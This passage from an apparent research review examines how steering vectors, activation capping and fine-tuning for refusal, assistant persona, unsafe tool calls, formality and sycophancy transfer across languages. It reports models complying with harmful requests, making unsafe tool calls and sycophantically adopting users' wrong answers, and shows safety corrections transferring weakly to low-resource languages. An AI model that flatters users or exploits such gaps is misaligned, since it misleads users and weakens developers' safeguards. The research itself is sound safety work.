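The vector reduced compliance with harmful requests by about twice as many percentage points in Bashkir and Tajik as in Belarusian. But as a share of the original compliance, the reduction was only 53% in Bashkir and Tajik, compared with 96% in Belarusian. Ivanova calls the effect in Bashkir and Tajik partial, which is the more useful description for anyone worried about the remaining harmful answers. The figures don't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests, which would be the obvious side effect.

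Vectors built from Bashkir and Tajik requests worked unreliably and failed even in those languages. Qwen hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in either language. On a scale from 0 (the two groups overlap) to 1 (they are fully separate), the separation was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.05 in Bashkir. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's then produces mostly noise. A developer building a sycophancy vector from Lao examples could have the same problem if the model barely detects flattery in Lao.

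The Bashkir and Tajik vectors also pointed in quite different directions from the English one. The English vector still halved compliance in both languages, so a steering vector can transfer between languages even when their own vectors are poorly aligned.

That matters for interpreting Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They compared refusal vectors for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with the English one in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected the translated requests and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The main measure was how much of the English vector each language retains:

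retained share = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the English refusal vector and r_lang is the vector for the other language. The share equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so it falls if r_lang points in a different direction or is short relative to r_en. It was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where the share was 27% and the cosine was 0.46, so the Swahili vector must have been about 59% as long as the English one (0.27 / 0.46).

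Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training does not reliably carry over to these languages, but their evidence comes from activations rather than answers. It suggests that the models' own refusal signal is weak or different in Hausa, for instance. It doesn't show that an English steering vector would fail there, since one partly worked in Bashkir and Tajik. Cultural adaptation made little difference to the directions, as the vectors for literal and adapted requests had cosines of at least 0.95 within each language.

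### The assistant direction in 31 languages

Unlike refusal, a model's manner as an assistant affects every answer. In 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues described the Assistant Axis, a direction in English that separates a model's normal assistant state from the states it enters when it plays a character. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues computed the same axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025.

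In each language, the model answered 50 questions twice over, once with no special instruction and once for each of 30 roles, such as a doctor, an alien or a soldier. A model judge kept only the answers that fully played the role. The axis is then

a = (average activation in the default state) − (average activation across the roles)

so moving along it in the positive direction makes the model more like an assistant and less like a character.

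The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Noise in the method can explain little of this variation, because two independent runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. The axes also seem to have kept much of their meaning. Yoo and colleagues found that in 26 of the 31 languages, the word the axis most inclines the model to produce was "recommendations" or "policies".

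With a cosine of 0.378, most of the English vector is at right angles to the Swahili axis. Pushing a Swahili activation one unit along the English axis moves it 0.38 units along the Swahili axis and 0.93 units at right angles to it (√(1 − 0.378²)). In Spanish, the same push moves the activation 0.91 units along the Spanish axis and 0.41 at right angles.

That sideways movement didn't much weaken the steering's effect on the target behavior. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, including Swahili, along with an instruction to play an amoral character. Steering toward the assistant state lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. Each language's own axis had slightly stronger effects than the English one, but the statistically reliable differences were only about 2 percentage points. Transfer was therefore good on average, even though the axes were poorly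 aligned in some languages. A count of harmful answers can't show what else, if anything, the sideways movement changed in the Swahili text.

### Text on the web, vocabulary and the Chinese exception

Alignment with English was closer in languages with more text, measured by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web (a correlation of 0.77). The average cosine fell from 0.85 in high-resource languages to 0.78 in medium-resource and 0.58 in low-resource ones. Axes were also shorter in languages with less text (a correlation of 0.90), which means the model's assistant state and its characters were closer together. The same trends appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

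Languages with a lot of text might also resemble English, so the researchers included both the amount of web text and the difference in basic vocabulary from English in one statistical model. Web text still predicted alignment, but vocabulary difference no longer did so reliably (p = 0.18). Splitting words into many tokens was still associated with poorer alignment after the researchers adjusted for the amount of text, so tokenization may be part of the explanation.

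The vocabulary check doesn't cover honorifics. But Swahili had the lowest alignment, and it doesn't force speakers to choose a respect level. Honorific grammar therefore can't be the main reason for poor alignment, though it might contribute.

Chinese is the clear exception to the trend. Its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language, and was also the longest of the 31. The other 29 non-English axes resembled one another (an average cosine of 0.79) much more than they resembled the Chinese one (0.51). Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant is also characterized by rule-following, because Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese. "Adherence" was among the words at the assistant end of the Chinese axis. If they are right, a developer can't predict the assistant's persona in a language only from how much text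 the language has, since training aimed at that language can change the persona.

Korean could be unusual in a different way, because a Korean axis may contain speech level as well as assistant-like conduct. The roles included a parent, an elder and a soldier, and Korean characters like these often use intimate or plain verb endings, while an assistant normally uses polite ones. Steering along a Korean axis could therefore change the endings directly, while an English axis could affect them only through a more general sense of social distance. Nobody has tested either possibility. The translations add uncertainty, because the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to preserve the level of formality, but it still had to choose a speech level for each Korean prompt.

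### A threshold that leaves only English alone

The result that bears most directly on side effects concerns a different way of using the axis. Steering adds the same push to every activation. Lu and colleagues also proposed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model drifts too far from its assistant state. It sets a minimum value τ for the activation's position along the axis:

if h · â < τ, then h′ = h + (τ − h · â) â

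In this formula, h is the activation and â is the axis scaled to length 1. The formula raises any activation below the threshold to the threshold and leaves others unchanged.

In an invented example, τ is 10 and the model's activations on ordinary answers average 12 in English, 9 in Spanish and 3 in Swahili. The cap does not change a typical English activation, but it raises a typical Spanish one by 1 and a typical Swahili one by 7.

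Qwen3-32B showed this pattern across all 31 languages. With the axis and thresholds calibrated in English, the English default state was above the threshold, and the default states of the other 30 languages were below it. Languages with less text were further below, so the cap would move them most. Among the non-English default states, the Chinese one was closest to the assistant end, but the cap would still move it.

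When the model answers an ordinary question in its default state, the drift that the cap is meant to prevent hasn't occurred, so any change to the answer is a side effect. A developer who tested the cap on ordinary English questions would probably find almost nothing wrong, because the cap is mostly inactive there. In Korean or Swahili, it would routinely intervene on ordinary questions. The developer couldn't detect this by checking that the axes align well or that steering transfers well. Spanish had the best-aligned axis, but its default state was still below the English threshold.

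Yoo and colleagues measured where the default states lie but did not apply the cap and compare the resulting answers. They also used averages, so some English activations may fall below the threshold and some Korean ones above it. The cap's changes to the text could be too small to notice, or even welcome. Across eight languages where they could measure it, the distance from the default state to a fully harmful answer was shorter in languages with less text, so a push toward the assistant end might make the model safer. But it might also make Korean answers stiffer or change their verb endings.

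A threshold for hedging or flattery could have the same problem. Suppose a developer steers against sycophancy only when the activation passes a level that ordinary English answers never reach. If ordinary Japanese answers are already above that level, because courtesy and flattery overlap in the measurement, the correction would always run in Japanese. A separate threshold for each language would avoid this, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that capping may need separate thresholds.

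### Tool use in five languages

Assistants increasingly act through tools, such as programs that send messages or sort job applications. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) built vectors for unsafe tool use in five languages and tested each vector in all five. In one test, a user asks the model to exclude job candidates who went to public school. A response counts as a violation if it proposes a working tool call that would carry out the harmful request, even if the response also contains a written refusal.

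How much of the effect carried over to another language varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against violations reduced them by 44 percentage points when the vector came from the same language as the request, but by only 20 points when it came from another. In Ministral 3 8B, the whole effect carried over, but it was only about 5 points. The researchers couldn't test a reduction in Qwen3.5-9B, because it made no unsafe calls in the trials they used to set the dose. When they steered Qwen toward unsafe calls instead, the effect was just as large when the vector came from another language.

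Individual language pairs varied widely around these averages. A Spanish vector reduced violations in Portuguese by 48 points in Llama. Vectors from other languages reduced violations in Hindi by only 5 points, whereas a Hindi vector reduced them by 40. Hindi and English had the least aligned vectors, and English was the worst source for Qwen. A developer who builds every vector in English may therefore be using one of the poorer sources.

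Vector alignment was a poor predictor of the size of the effect in different models. Ministral had the best-aligned vectors, with an average cosine of 0.90, but the smallest effects. A vector built from examples in all five languages also worked in Arabic, which was not one of them. It lowered violations in Llama by 22 points, though this was measured on only 11 scenarios.

### Source languages and test languages

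Transfer can also depend on which of two languages is the source, which the angle between their vectors can't show. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Evil Vectors Is Directionally Asymmetric* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies vectors that make a model take on a malicious persona. According to Yoo and colleagues, it found that these vectors transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse.

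Ivanova's results for refusal fit this, since English was a good source and Bashkir a bad one. Results for figures of speech seem at first to show the opposite. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They gave four models a plain image caption to continue and counted how often the continuation contained the intended figure. With vectors from another language, the average rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4% over 408 comparisons, rising significantly in 233 and falling significantly in 6.

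In Qwen3-8B, vectors from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, while vectors from other languages left the Bengali rate almost unchanged (−0.6 points). German vectors raised the rate in other languages by only 6.7 points on average, while vectors from other languages raised the German rate by 19.4. Part of this contrast arises because the averages exclude tests of a vector in its own language. The Bengali source average therefore leaves out Bengali, where steering hardly worked, and the German one leaves out German, where it worked best. If the source language made no difference, Bengali would still average about 13 points as a source and German about 10. The rest of the gap suggests that Bengali was the better source.

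Bengali may have been a good source of vectors for figures of speech, when Bashkir was a bad one for refusal, because people had written and labeled the Bengali metaphors. Qwen may also recognize a Bengali metaphor without being able to produce one. Even when asked outright for a particular figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced it in only 20.8% of its Bengali answers, compared with 61.1% for Ministral. Steering toward figures of speech in Bengali also worked better with Ministral. A vector can make a model use a skill it already has in a language more often, but it probably can't add a missing one.

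That limit doesn't apply to reducing a behavior, because a model needs no special skill to stop flattering. Replacing the flattery with something suitable is harder. For example, a candid but courteous answer in Korean requires command of the honorific system, and a model with a weak grasp of it might use a simpler verb ending.

The effect also depended on the type of behavior. Steering with vectors from other languages added 17.2 points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. Sarcasm is the closest of the four to register because it depends on what speaker and listener know about each other. But it was also rare to begin with, and steering within a single language had the least effect on it too, so the low figure may have little to do with transfer between languages.

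### Averaging over several languages

If vectors from different languages share a component, their average should point closer to that component than the individual vectors do. Suppose each language's vector is the sum of a shared part and a language-specific part, v = s + u, where the two parts are equally long and all the parts are at right angles to one another. Any two languages' vectors then have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part. In an average of five vectors, the shared part keeps its full length, while the language-specific parts average to a vector 1/√5, or 45%, as long as each of them. The average therefore has a cosine of 0.91 with the shared part.

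Liu and colleagues tested this by averaging the vectors from the other languages. The average did at least as well as the test language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. When they removed the component along this average from a language's own vector, the remainder did worse than the full vector in all 24. But the shared component may include more than figurative language. The comparison examples were image captions, so the vectors could also carry a difference in genre. Averages built from the wrong figures of speech also raised the rate.

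Laurent and colleagues compared a vector made from English sentiment words with one made from words in 11 languages. In Gemma-3, the multilingual vector raised the success rate from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa, but made almost no difference in Javanese. In Qwen3, it lowered the rate in Chinese from 53.4% to 48.0%, perhaps because Qwen is specialized for Chinese.

Averaging steering vectors from several languages keeps whatever the vectors have in common, including things the developer didn't intend. If the flattering examples in Korean, Japanese and Javanese all use more honorifics than the candid ones, the averaged vector could represent respect as well as flattery. Adding English and Swahili examples would dilute the respect component. The developer could also write both answers in each Korean pair at the same speech level, so that speech level cancels out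 when one is subtracted from the other.

### Doses that don't fit the language

Even a well-aligned vector can be too strong for a language. In the sentiment study's Javanese case, the vector was 2.5 times as long as a typical activation at α = 1 and would still be 1.25 times as long at α = 0.5. English and Chinese activations in Gemma-3 were much longer, with lengths in the model reaching more than 10,000, so the same vector at α = 1 could be half the length of an activation or less.

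At full strength, Gemma-3's output in lower-resource languages collapsed into incoherent text. In Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, the English vector caused widespread collapse at high strengths, while the multilingual vector was generally more stable. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the multilingual vector is more stable because it is shorter, since averaging vectors that point in partly different directions reduces the length. If so, a developer could get some of the same benefit just by lowering α.

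The mismatch is more severe in some models than in others. In Qwen3-32B, Yoo and colleagues found that average activation length ranged from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese, a ratio of only 1.5. They scaled each steering dose to the language's own average, which is easy to do and removes this cause of uneven effects. However, the same relative dose can still have different effects in different languages.

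The success rates in the sentiment study reflect both transfer and a side effect, since text in the wrong language counted as a failure. The rate of 25.6% in Sundanese could mean that the sentiment rarely changed, or that it often changed but the model switched to Indonesian. Only the first problem would call for stronger steering. Laurent and colleagues also chose the best set of layers separately for each language, so one setting for all 11 would probably have done worse.

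### Side effects outside English

A few studies have also measured side effects in the language where they applied the vector. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) steered a multilingual model toward refusing harmful requests in several Indic languages. Among requests that the model had previously complied with, steering restored refusal in 65% of the harmful cases and caused refusal in 4% of the harmless ones. A random vector of the same size changed about 13% of answers, so most of the effect depended on the steering vector's direction. The sample was small, so the true rate of false refusals could be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Averaging over several languages could also hide a higher rate in one of them.

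The same experiment gives another reason not to rely on directions alone. A different vector, taken from the point where the model begins its answer, cleanly distinguished refusals from compliance, but steering with it changed at most one answer in five trials.

BabelSteering (Stein, Meier and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a correction's side effects differ by language. It applies refusal vectors built in English to eight languages. According to Bonás and colleagues, it measures false refusals and general task performance as well as refusals of harmful requests. Yoo and colleagues cite it as evidence that English vectors can increase refusals of harmful requests across languages. The side effects could still differ. For example, a vector could increase refusals of harmful requests in two languages but raise false refusals by 2 points in English and 10 in the other language.

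| Study | Behavior steered | Other outcome measured | Languages of that measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Figures of speech | Coherence | Six |
| Laurent and colleagues | Sentiment | Staying in the right language | Eleven |
| Yoo and colleagues | Assistant persona | Garbled or repetitive text | Nine |
| Bonás and colleagues | Unsafe tool calls | Ordinary tool use | English only |
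| *Decided Upstream, Written Late* | Refusal | Refusal of harmless requests | Several Indic languages |
| BabelSteering | Refusal | False refusals, task performance | Eight |

Half of these measurements are checks for damaged text. They can detect the collapse caused by a badly chosen steering strength, and Liu and colleagues found that steering lowered average coherence even where it produced more figures of speech. A fluent Korean answer that had switched from the polite 틀렸어요 to the casual 틀렸어 would pass all three checks. It would probably pass the others too, since a model can use a tool correctly or answer a harmless question while being rude. Researchers in this area have hardly studied register, except in experiments that steer formality itself.

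Bonás and colleagues found that ordinary tool use in English changed by less than 3 points in either direction, but that result does not cover Hindi. Llama's Hindi answers barely responded to vectors from other languages, so a developer with Hindi users might raise the dose until the answers changed. No measurement shows how that dose would affect ordinary Hindi requests.

Partial transfer therefore makes side effects harder to compare. Llama's unsafe calls fell by 44 points with a vector from the same language and by 20 with one from another. If the effect were proportional to the dose, matching the larger reduction would take 2.2 times the dose, and any proportional side effect would also be 2.2 times as large. Verb endings might not change in proportion. In the earlier invented example, a dose of 2 leaves them polite, but 2.2 times that dose does not.

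## Steering formality and politeness themselves

If a sycophancy correction changes Korean verb endings, it probably does so by shifting the model's internal representation of register. One study found slang features that lower formality in nine languages, and another found that honorific level can be read from the activations of a small Japanese model. Neither showed that shifting these representations changes verb endings.

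### Slang in three languages

For *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences around words that have both slang and literal uses, so that only the context separates the two. For example, "fire" is literal in "there was a big fire in London" and praise in "That movie was straight fire." The English set has 2,835 examples of 130 words, but the Hebrew set covers only 18 words and the Russian set only 15.

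They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the ambiguous word. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large stock, then broke each activation down. The stock here held 131,072 features, and each got a score in each language:

Δᵢ = P(fᵢ > 0 | slang) − P(fᵢ > 0 | literal)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, so Δᵢ is how much more often the feature is active in slang than in literal use. One feature in layer 20 was active for 59.9% of slang uses and 7.8% of literal uses in English, a difference of 52 percentage points. For the same feature, the difference was only 21 points in Hebrew and 27 in Russian.

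Kialy and colleagues compared the 100 top-scoring features in each language. In layer 20, ten features appeared on all three lists, 30 on two and 210 on only one. Layer 9 gave nearly the same split (9, 32 and 209). When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists never had more than seven features in common. The overlap is therefore real, but it covers only about 4% of the distinct features on the lists.

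### Steering toward slang

The steering vector was the average of the ten shared features' directions. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "The exam results were", in nine languages. The vector was applied at strengths from −150 (most formal) to 100 (most informal). Six of the languages, German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic, had not been used to find the features. GPT-4o mini scored every completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

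Formality fell in all nine languages as the steering strength increased. Across the six new languages, the average score fell from 0.548 at the formal end to 0.245 at the informal end, with most of the change on the informal side. The correlation between strength and formality was −0.51 in both Japanese and English, and weakest in Georgian, at −0.33. Random vectors left the scores flat in English and German, the only languages in which the researchers tried them.

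The model also used local slang. It completed "In my opinion, the movie was" with the Russian бомба (*bomba*, literally "bomb", meaning something great), which is not a translation of any English phrase in the prompt.

A feature can apparently matter in a language even if it doesn't rank in that language's top 20. Kialy and colleagues steered each of the three source languages with features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two but not for the language itself. The correlations were stronger, from −0.72 to −0.77 in layer 20, although these sets may have included some of the ten shared features. A developer therefore can't assume that a feature found only in English and Russian won't affect Hebrew.

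These results all come from one model, and the scores are weaker evidence in some languages than in others. Fluent speakers rated 30 completions each in German, English, Hebrew and Russian. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62 overall, with 0.80 in German and 0.77 in English but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Nobody checked the judge in Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic. About 10% of the completions were in the wrong language, usually English. In Japanese, more than 95% were in the right language, so language switching can explain little of the result there.

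### What a formality score leaves out

The judge gave each completion a single score, and neither the paper nor its appendices report counts of honorifics, verb endings or forms of address. In Japanese, a text can become less formal without becoming less polite to the reader. These four sentences all mean roughly that a film was very interesting.

| Sentence | Wording | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| 映画はとても面白かったです。 (*eiga wa totemo omoshirokatta desu*) | Neutral | Polite |
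| 映画はめっちゃ面白かったです。 (*eiga wa meccha omoshirokatta desu*) | Slang | Polite |
| 映画はとても面白かった。 (*eiga wa totemo omoshirokatta*) | Neutral | Plain |
| 本作は非常に興味深いものであった。 (*honsaku wa hijō ni kyōmibukai mono de atta*) | Formal, written | Plain |

The second and third sentences are both less formal than the first, but only the third lacks the polite ending. A fall in the judge's score could reflect either change. The fourth sentence, which would suit a printed review, is the most formal of the four, but it also has a plain ending.

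Steering toward formality could therefore also remove polite endings. Kialy and colleagues report that strong formal steering produced measured, explanatory prose in every language, and Japanese explanatory prose often uses plain endings. If the steered Japanese text also used plain endings, polite endings would be most common at moderate steering strengths and rarer at both extremes.

The test sentences also rarely give the model anyone to address. A German speaker can finish "The exam results were" without choosing between *du* and *Sie*. But Japanese puts the verb last, so a full Japanese completion has to end in a polite or plain form. The paper lists its ten features by number and the autoencoders are public, so another team could repeat the steering and count the endings fairly easily. They shouldn't rely on a model judge alone for the counting, since Jeong and colleagues found that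 such judges confuse the two polite levels of Korean.

Kialy and colleagues also caution that slang is different from informal register. Slang is vocabulary that comes and goes with a group, but a speaker can be informal without using any. For example, a Korean speaker can switch to the intimate speech level with a friend without using slang.

### Two strangers on a forum

In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had Gemma-3-27B translate English sentences from chats, phone calls and call centers. For each sentence, the test set marks the words that make a translation formal or informal, such as a pronoun or a verb form, so the experiments could count these words instead of having a judge estimate the tone.

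In one condition, the model got no instruction about register. In another, it was told that the text came from a public forum discussion between two people who had just met. The next table shows what share of the chat-sentence translations were formal, counting only translations that contained one of the marked forms.

| Language | No instruction | Two strangers on a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.4% | 2.2% |
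| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| German | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| Japanese | 36.8% | 72.3% |
| Hindi | 68.2% | 89.8% |

The description nearly doubled the formal share in Japanese but made little difference in German, even though the model produced formal German every time it was told outright to use a formal register. Merx and colleagues conclude that the model was following each language's customs, since Germans, Spaniards and Italians tend to address strangers online informally.

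This complicates the grammar explanation for side effects. German grammar forces a choice between *du* and *Sie*, but changing the described relationship hardly affected that choice, because both versions of the situation called for *du*. Similarly, a correction that altered the model's estimate of social distance might change the endings in Japanese and Hindi but not the German pronouns, because German custom switches from familiar to polite at a different distance.

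The situation matters as much as the language. Without instructions, 78.0% of the German call-center translations were formal. Casual German chats contain almost no *Sie*, so a developer who tested a correction on them could miss that it removes *Sie*, then release it to a bank whose customers expect *Sie* in every message.

These results come from instructions given to a translator, and a steering vector might behave differently. The Japanese figures are also shaky, because only 39% of the Japanese translations contained a form the test could score.

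### Reading honorifics from a Japanese model

A steering vector can act on honorifics only if the model's activations represent them in a usable way. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested this in TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model from Sakana AI and the Institute of Science Tokyo. Braun wrote 56 pairs of scenarios for each of four features of Japanese. The two scenarios in each honorific pair differ in the relationship between speaker and listener, which changes the appropriate verb form.

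For each feature, Braun trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to distinguish the two scenarios. Guessing would be right half the time. Braun also tested whether the model gave the other wording the higher probability when the scenario switched.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Wording switched with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Honorific level | 96% | 93% |
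| Who an unstated subject is | 48% | 77% |
| In-group or out-group | 38% | 79% |
| Indirect refusal | 95% | 43% |

The in-group items include the choice between *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give" but differ in whose side the speaker takes.

Honorific level was easy to read from the model's activations. Even the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is how developers make a steering vector, separated the scenarios with 95% accuracy. A random direction reached 64% rather than the expected 50%, presumably because Braun reports the best of the model's 28 layers in each case.

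The probes did no better than chance on unstated subjects and in-group relations, although the scenario often changed the model's wording. Braun infers that the model computes these subjects and relations as it writes. If so, a steering vector taken from the end of the prompt would not capture them. A correction could therefore disturb some kinds of social marking and not others, even within Japanese.

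Indirect refusals show that a probe can detect information that the model makes little use of. Braun attributes this to the test items, in which the indirect answers were longer than the direct ones and the paired scenarios also differed in other wording. The honorific items could have a milder version of this wording problem, because a scenario about a client's senior manager has to use different words from one about a friend. The probe may therefore be partly detecting who the prompt mentions.

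The 93% figure for honorifics is also doubtful. Braun reports that the model preferred the correct wording on 31 of the 56 items (55%) in one scenario and 19 (34%) in the other. The 93% figure implies that its preference switched between scenarios on 52 items. If the correct wording also switched, the model was right in both scenarios or wrong in both on those 52 items, so the two counts could differ by at most four, but they differ by 12. If the correct wording was the same in both scenarios, the preference could have switched on at most 50 items. At least one of these measures must work differently from its description. The probe results don't depend on these measures.

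Braun proposes steering honorifics with the difference between the averages, testing several layers and strengths, and checking that the model's English doesn't get worse, but the paper reports no steering experiments. It also has no English version of the scenarios, so it can't show whether a vector built from English examples would overlap with the Japanese honorific direction at all.

### Honorifics before any correction

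How often an unmodified model uses honorifics depends heavily on the task. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose Wikipedia counts appeared earlier, also had six models write paragraphs about named people. The models wrote some paragraphs directly in Hindi or Bengali, and wrote the others in English before translating them. Each cell gives the share of paragraphs that used honorific forms.

| Model | Hindi, direct | Hindi, translated | Bengali, direct | Bengali, translated |
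|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 37.9% | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.9% | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6% | 35.1% | 97.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 72.9% | 49.9% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.9% | 28.8% | 75.8% | 35.2% |
| Wikipedia | 77.9% | | 86.6% | |

Drafting in English and then translating lowered the share in ten of the twelve comparisons, and halved it in both languages for Llama. The English draft doesn't indicate how much respect each person is due, so the model has to add that when it translates, and often it doesn't. A developer who checked a correction by translating English answers into Bengali could see far fewer honorifics than users do, with or without the correction.

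Models also differ in how often they use honorifics by default. Llama used them in nearly every Bengali paragraph it wrote directly, a higher rate than Wikipedia's, while Gemma used them in about a quarter. If a correction lowered Llama's rate from 99.6% to 87%, it would bring that rate closer to Wikipedia's, and a developer who counted every lost honorific as harm would mistake an improvement for damage.

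GPT-4o labeled the paragraphs. In a check on Wikipedia articles, its labels matched those of native speakers 93% of the time in Hindi and 85% in Bengali, so small differences in the Bengali columns mean little. The models are from 2025 or earlier. All the forms refer to the person in the paragraph, and a model might follow a different pattern when it addresses its own user.

In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese, and examined how it addressed the supervisor. When told only to translate, it kept the supervisor's first name and added the respectful suffix *-san* or *-sama*. When told that the supervisor was Japanese, it switched to the family name. When given a full briefing on Japanese business etiquette, it used job titles, as that etiquette calls for.

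The emails' directness barely changed from one prompt to the next, so GPT-4.5 could evidently vary the form of address without changing how direct it was. A sycophancy correction should do the reverse and make the model more direct without changing its forms of address. The result is encouraging, but the study covers only 15 translations, and a model that can change one without the other when instructed might still change both when steered.

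Fifty native speakers rated how appropriate each email was on a seven-point scale. The versions with first names averaged 5.52, those with family names 5.72, and those written after the full briefing 5.83. The last two did not differ significantly. A form of address that breaks the rules of Japanese business writing therefore lowered the average rating by about a third of a point at most. If a correction caused the same mistake, general ratings of whole answers might not reveal it.

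### From sycophancy to honorifics

A sycophancy correction could change honorifics by this route only if it shifted the model's register and that shift changed the verb endings or pronouns. The evidence for the second step is incomplete. Steering lowers formality scores in languages with honorifics, and a small Japanese model represents honorific level in a form that steering could use, but nobody has steered formality or honorific level and counted the resulting honorific forms.

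The first step has no direct evidence. None of these studies built a sycophancy vector, and the sycophancy experiments described earlier didn't measure register outside English. Gemma-2-9B would be a good place to start, because Sun and colleagues have already raised and lowered its sycophancy through features for being in a conversation, and Kialy and colleagues have lowered its formality through features for slang. It would be easy to check whether the conversation features also affect formality, or whether the slang features also affect sycophancy.

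The size of the shift in register also matters. Suppose a sycophancy vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the slang direction (an invented figure), and a developer applies it in the same layer at a strength of 100. This moves the model 20 units along the slang direction. The smallest dose that Kialy and colleagues tested was 50, so they have no data on a shift this small. It might do nothing, or it might change the endings if they switch at a threshold and the model is already close to it. The results of Ong and colleagues suggest that the cosine alone wouldn't be enough to predict the effect.

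The slang features may also help explain the direction of the change. Kialy and colleagues found that the two strongest slang features promote words such as "awesome", "coolest" and "dope", as well as "dudes" and "homie". Much of the slang in their data is praise, like "fire", so the features may represent enthusiasm as well as informality. A sycophancy vector built from gushing answers could easily overlap with them. Subtracting it would then make Korean answers stiffer, even though removing warmth might make them ruder.

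## Fine-tuning and written instructions that cross languages

A developer can at least compare a steering vector with the directions for slang or honorifics before using it. Fine-tuning produces no single vector to compare, and its effect on a Korean sentence depends on both the sentence and the training.

### How training in English changes Korean answers

In most parts of a layer, the model multiplies an activation x by a grid of weights W to get an output, y = Wx. Suppose a developer trains the model on one token of an English answer. After that step, a later activation x′ at the same place in the model gives an output that differs from the old one by

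Δy = −η g (x · x′)

Here x is the activation from the English example, and η is the step size. The gradient g is the direction in which moving y makes the desired answer less likely, and the minus sign moves y the opposite way. The product x · x′ is large when the two activations overlap.

In a toy model, the English training example produces the activation (2, 1), and a Korean sentence with the same meaning produces (1, 1). The dot product of these two activations is 3, while the dot product of the English activation with itself is 5. The Korean sentence therefore gets 60% of the English example's change, although the training contained no Korean. A sentence with the activation (−1, 2) doesn't change, because its dot product with the English activation is 0.

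Real training repeats this step thousands of times in nearly every layer, and each changed layer feeds the next one. A correction affects Korean wherever the two languages share features, but it also affects any Korean sentence whose activations overlap with those of the training examples for another reason, such as a courteous tone. Nobody can identify those overlaps by inspecting the finished weights. A developer can switch off a steering vector when the user writes in Korean, but can't undo fine-tuning this way unless they stored the weight changes separately.

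### Training against sycophancy in several languages

*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) directly tests this kind of transfer. After training against sycophancy on English examples only, Qwen 2.5 7B answered new prompts translated into Chinese. Its average sycophancy rate on these prompts fell from 97.5% to 75.2%, so the correction transferred only partly. The drop was largest on politics (98.4% to 62.3%) and smallest on philosophy (95.5% to 83.2%).

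Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, report larger reductions. They taught three models to choose among asking for clarification, going along with the user and contradicting the user. The reward for a conversation was

R = η·A − α·Q − β·C − γ·S

A is 1 if the final answer is correct. Q is the number of clarifying questions, C is the number of times the model contradicts a user who gave no misleading hint, and S is 1 if the model agrees with a misleading hint. The Greek letters are adjustable weights from 0 to 1. Elsewhere, the same letters stand for step size and steering strength.

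Suppose η is 1 and the other weights are 0.5, and a user claims that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987. Correcting the date earns 1 point, correcting it after asking one question earns 0.5, and agreeing earns −0.5. A Korean answer that ends in the intimate 틀렸어 earns the same reward as one that ends in the polite 틀렸어요, so this reward provides no incentive to keep polite endings.

During training, a simulated user posed as a novice or an expert, and the model tried each situation 64 times. Ranaldi and Pucci found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and trained the model on the best conversation that followed it. The next table shows how often the models adopted the user's wrong answer before and after training on English examples.

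| Model | Knowledge, English | Knowledge, multilingual | Arithmetic, English | Arithmetic, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% → 12% | 59% → 15% | 56% → 14% | 62% → 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 8% | 54% → 12% | 47% → 9% | 55% → 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% → 9% | 59% → 13% | 55% → 11% | 68% → 16% |

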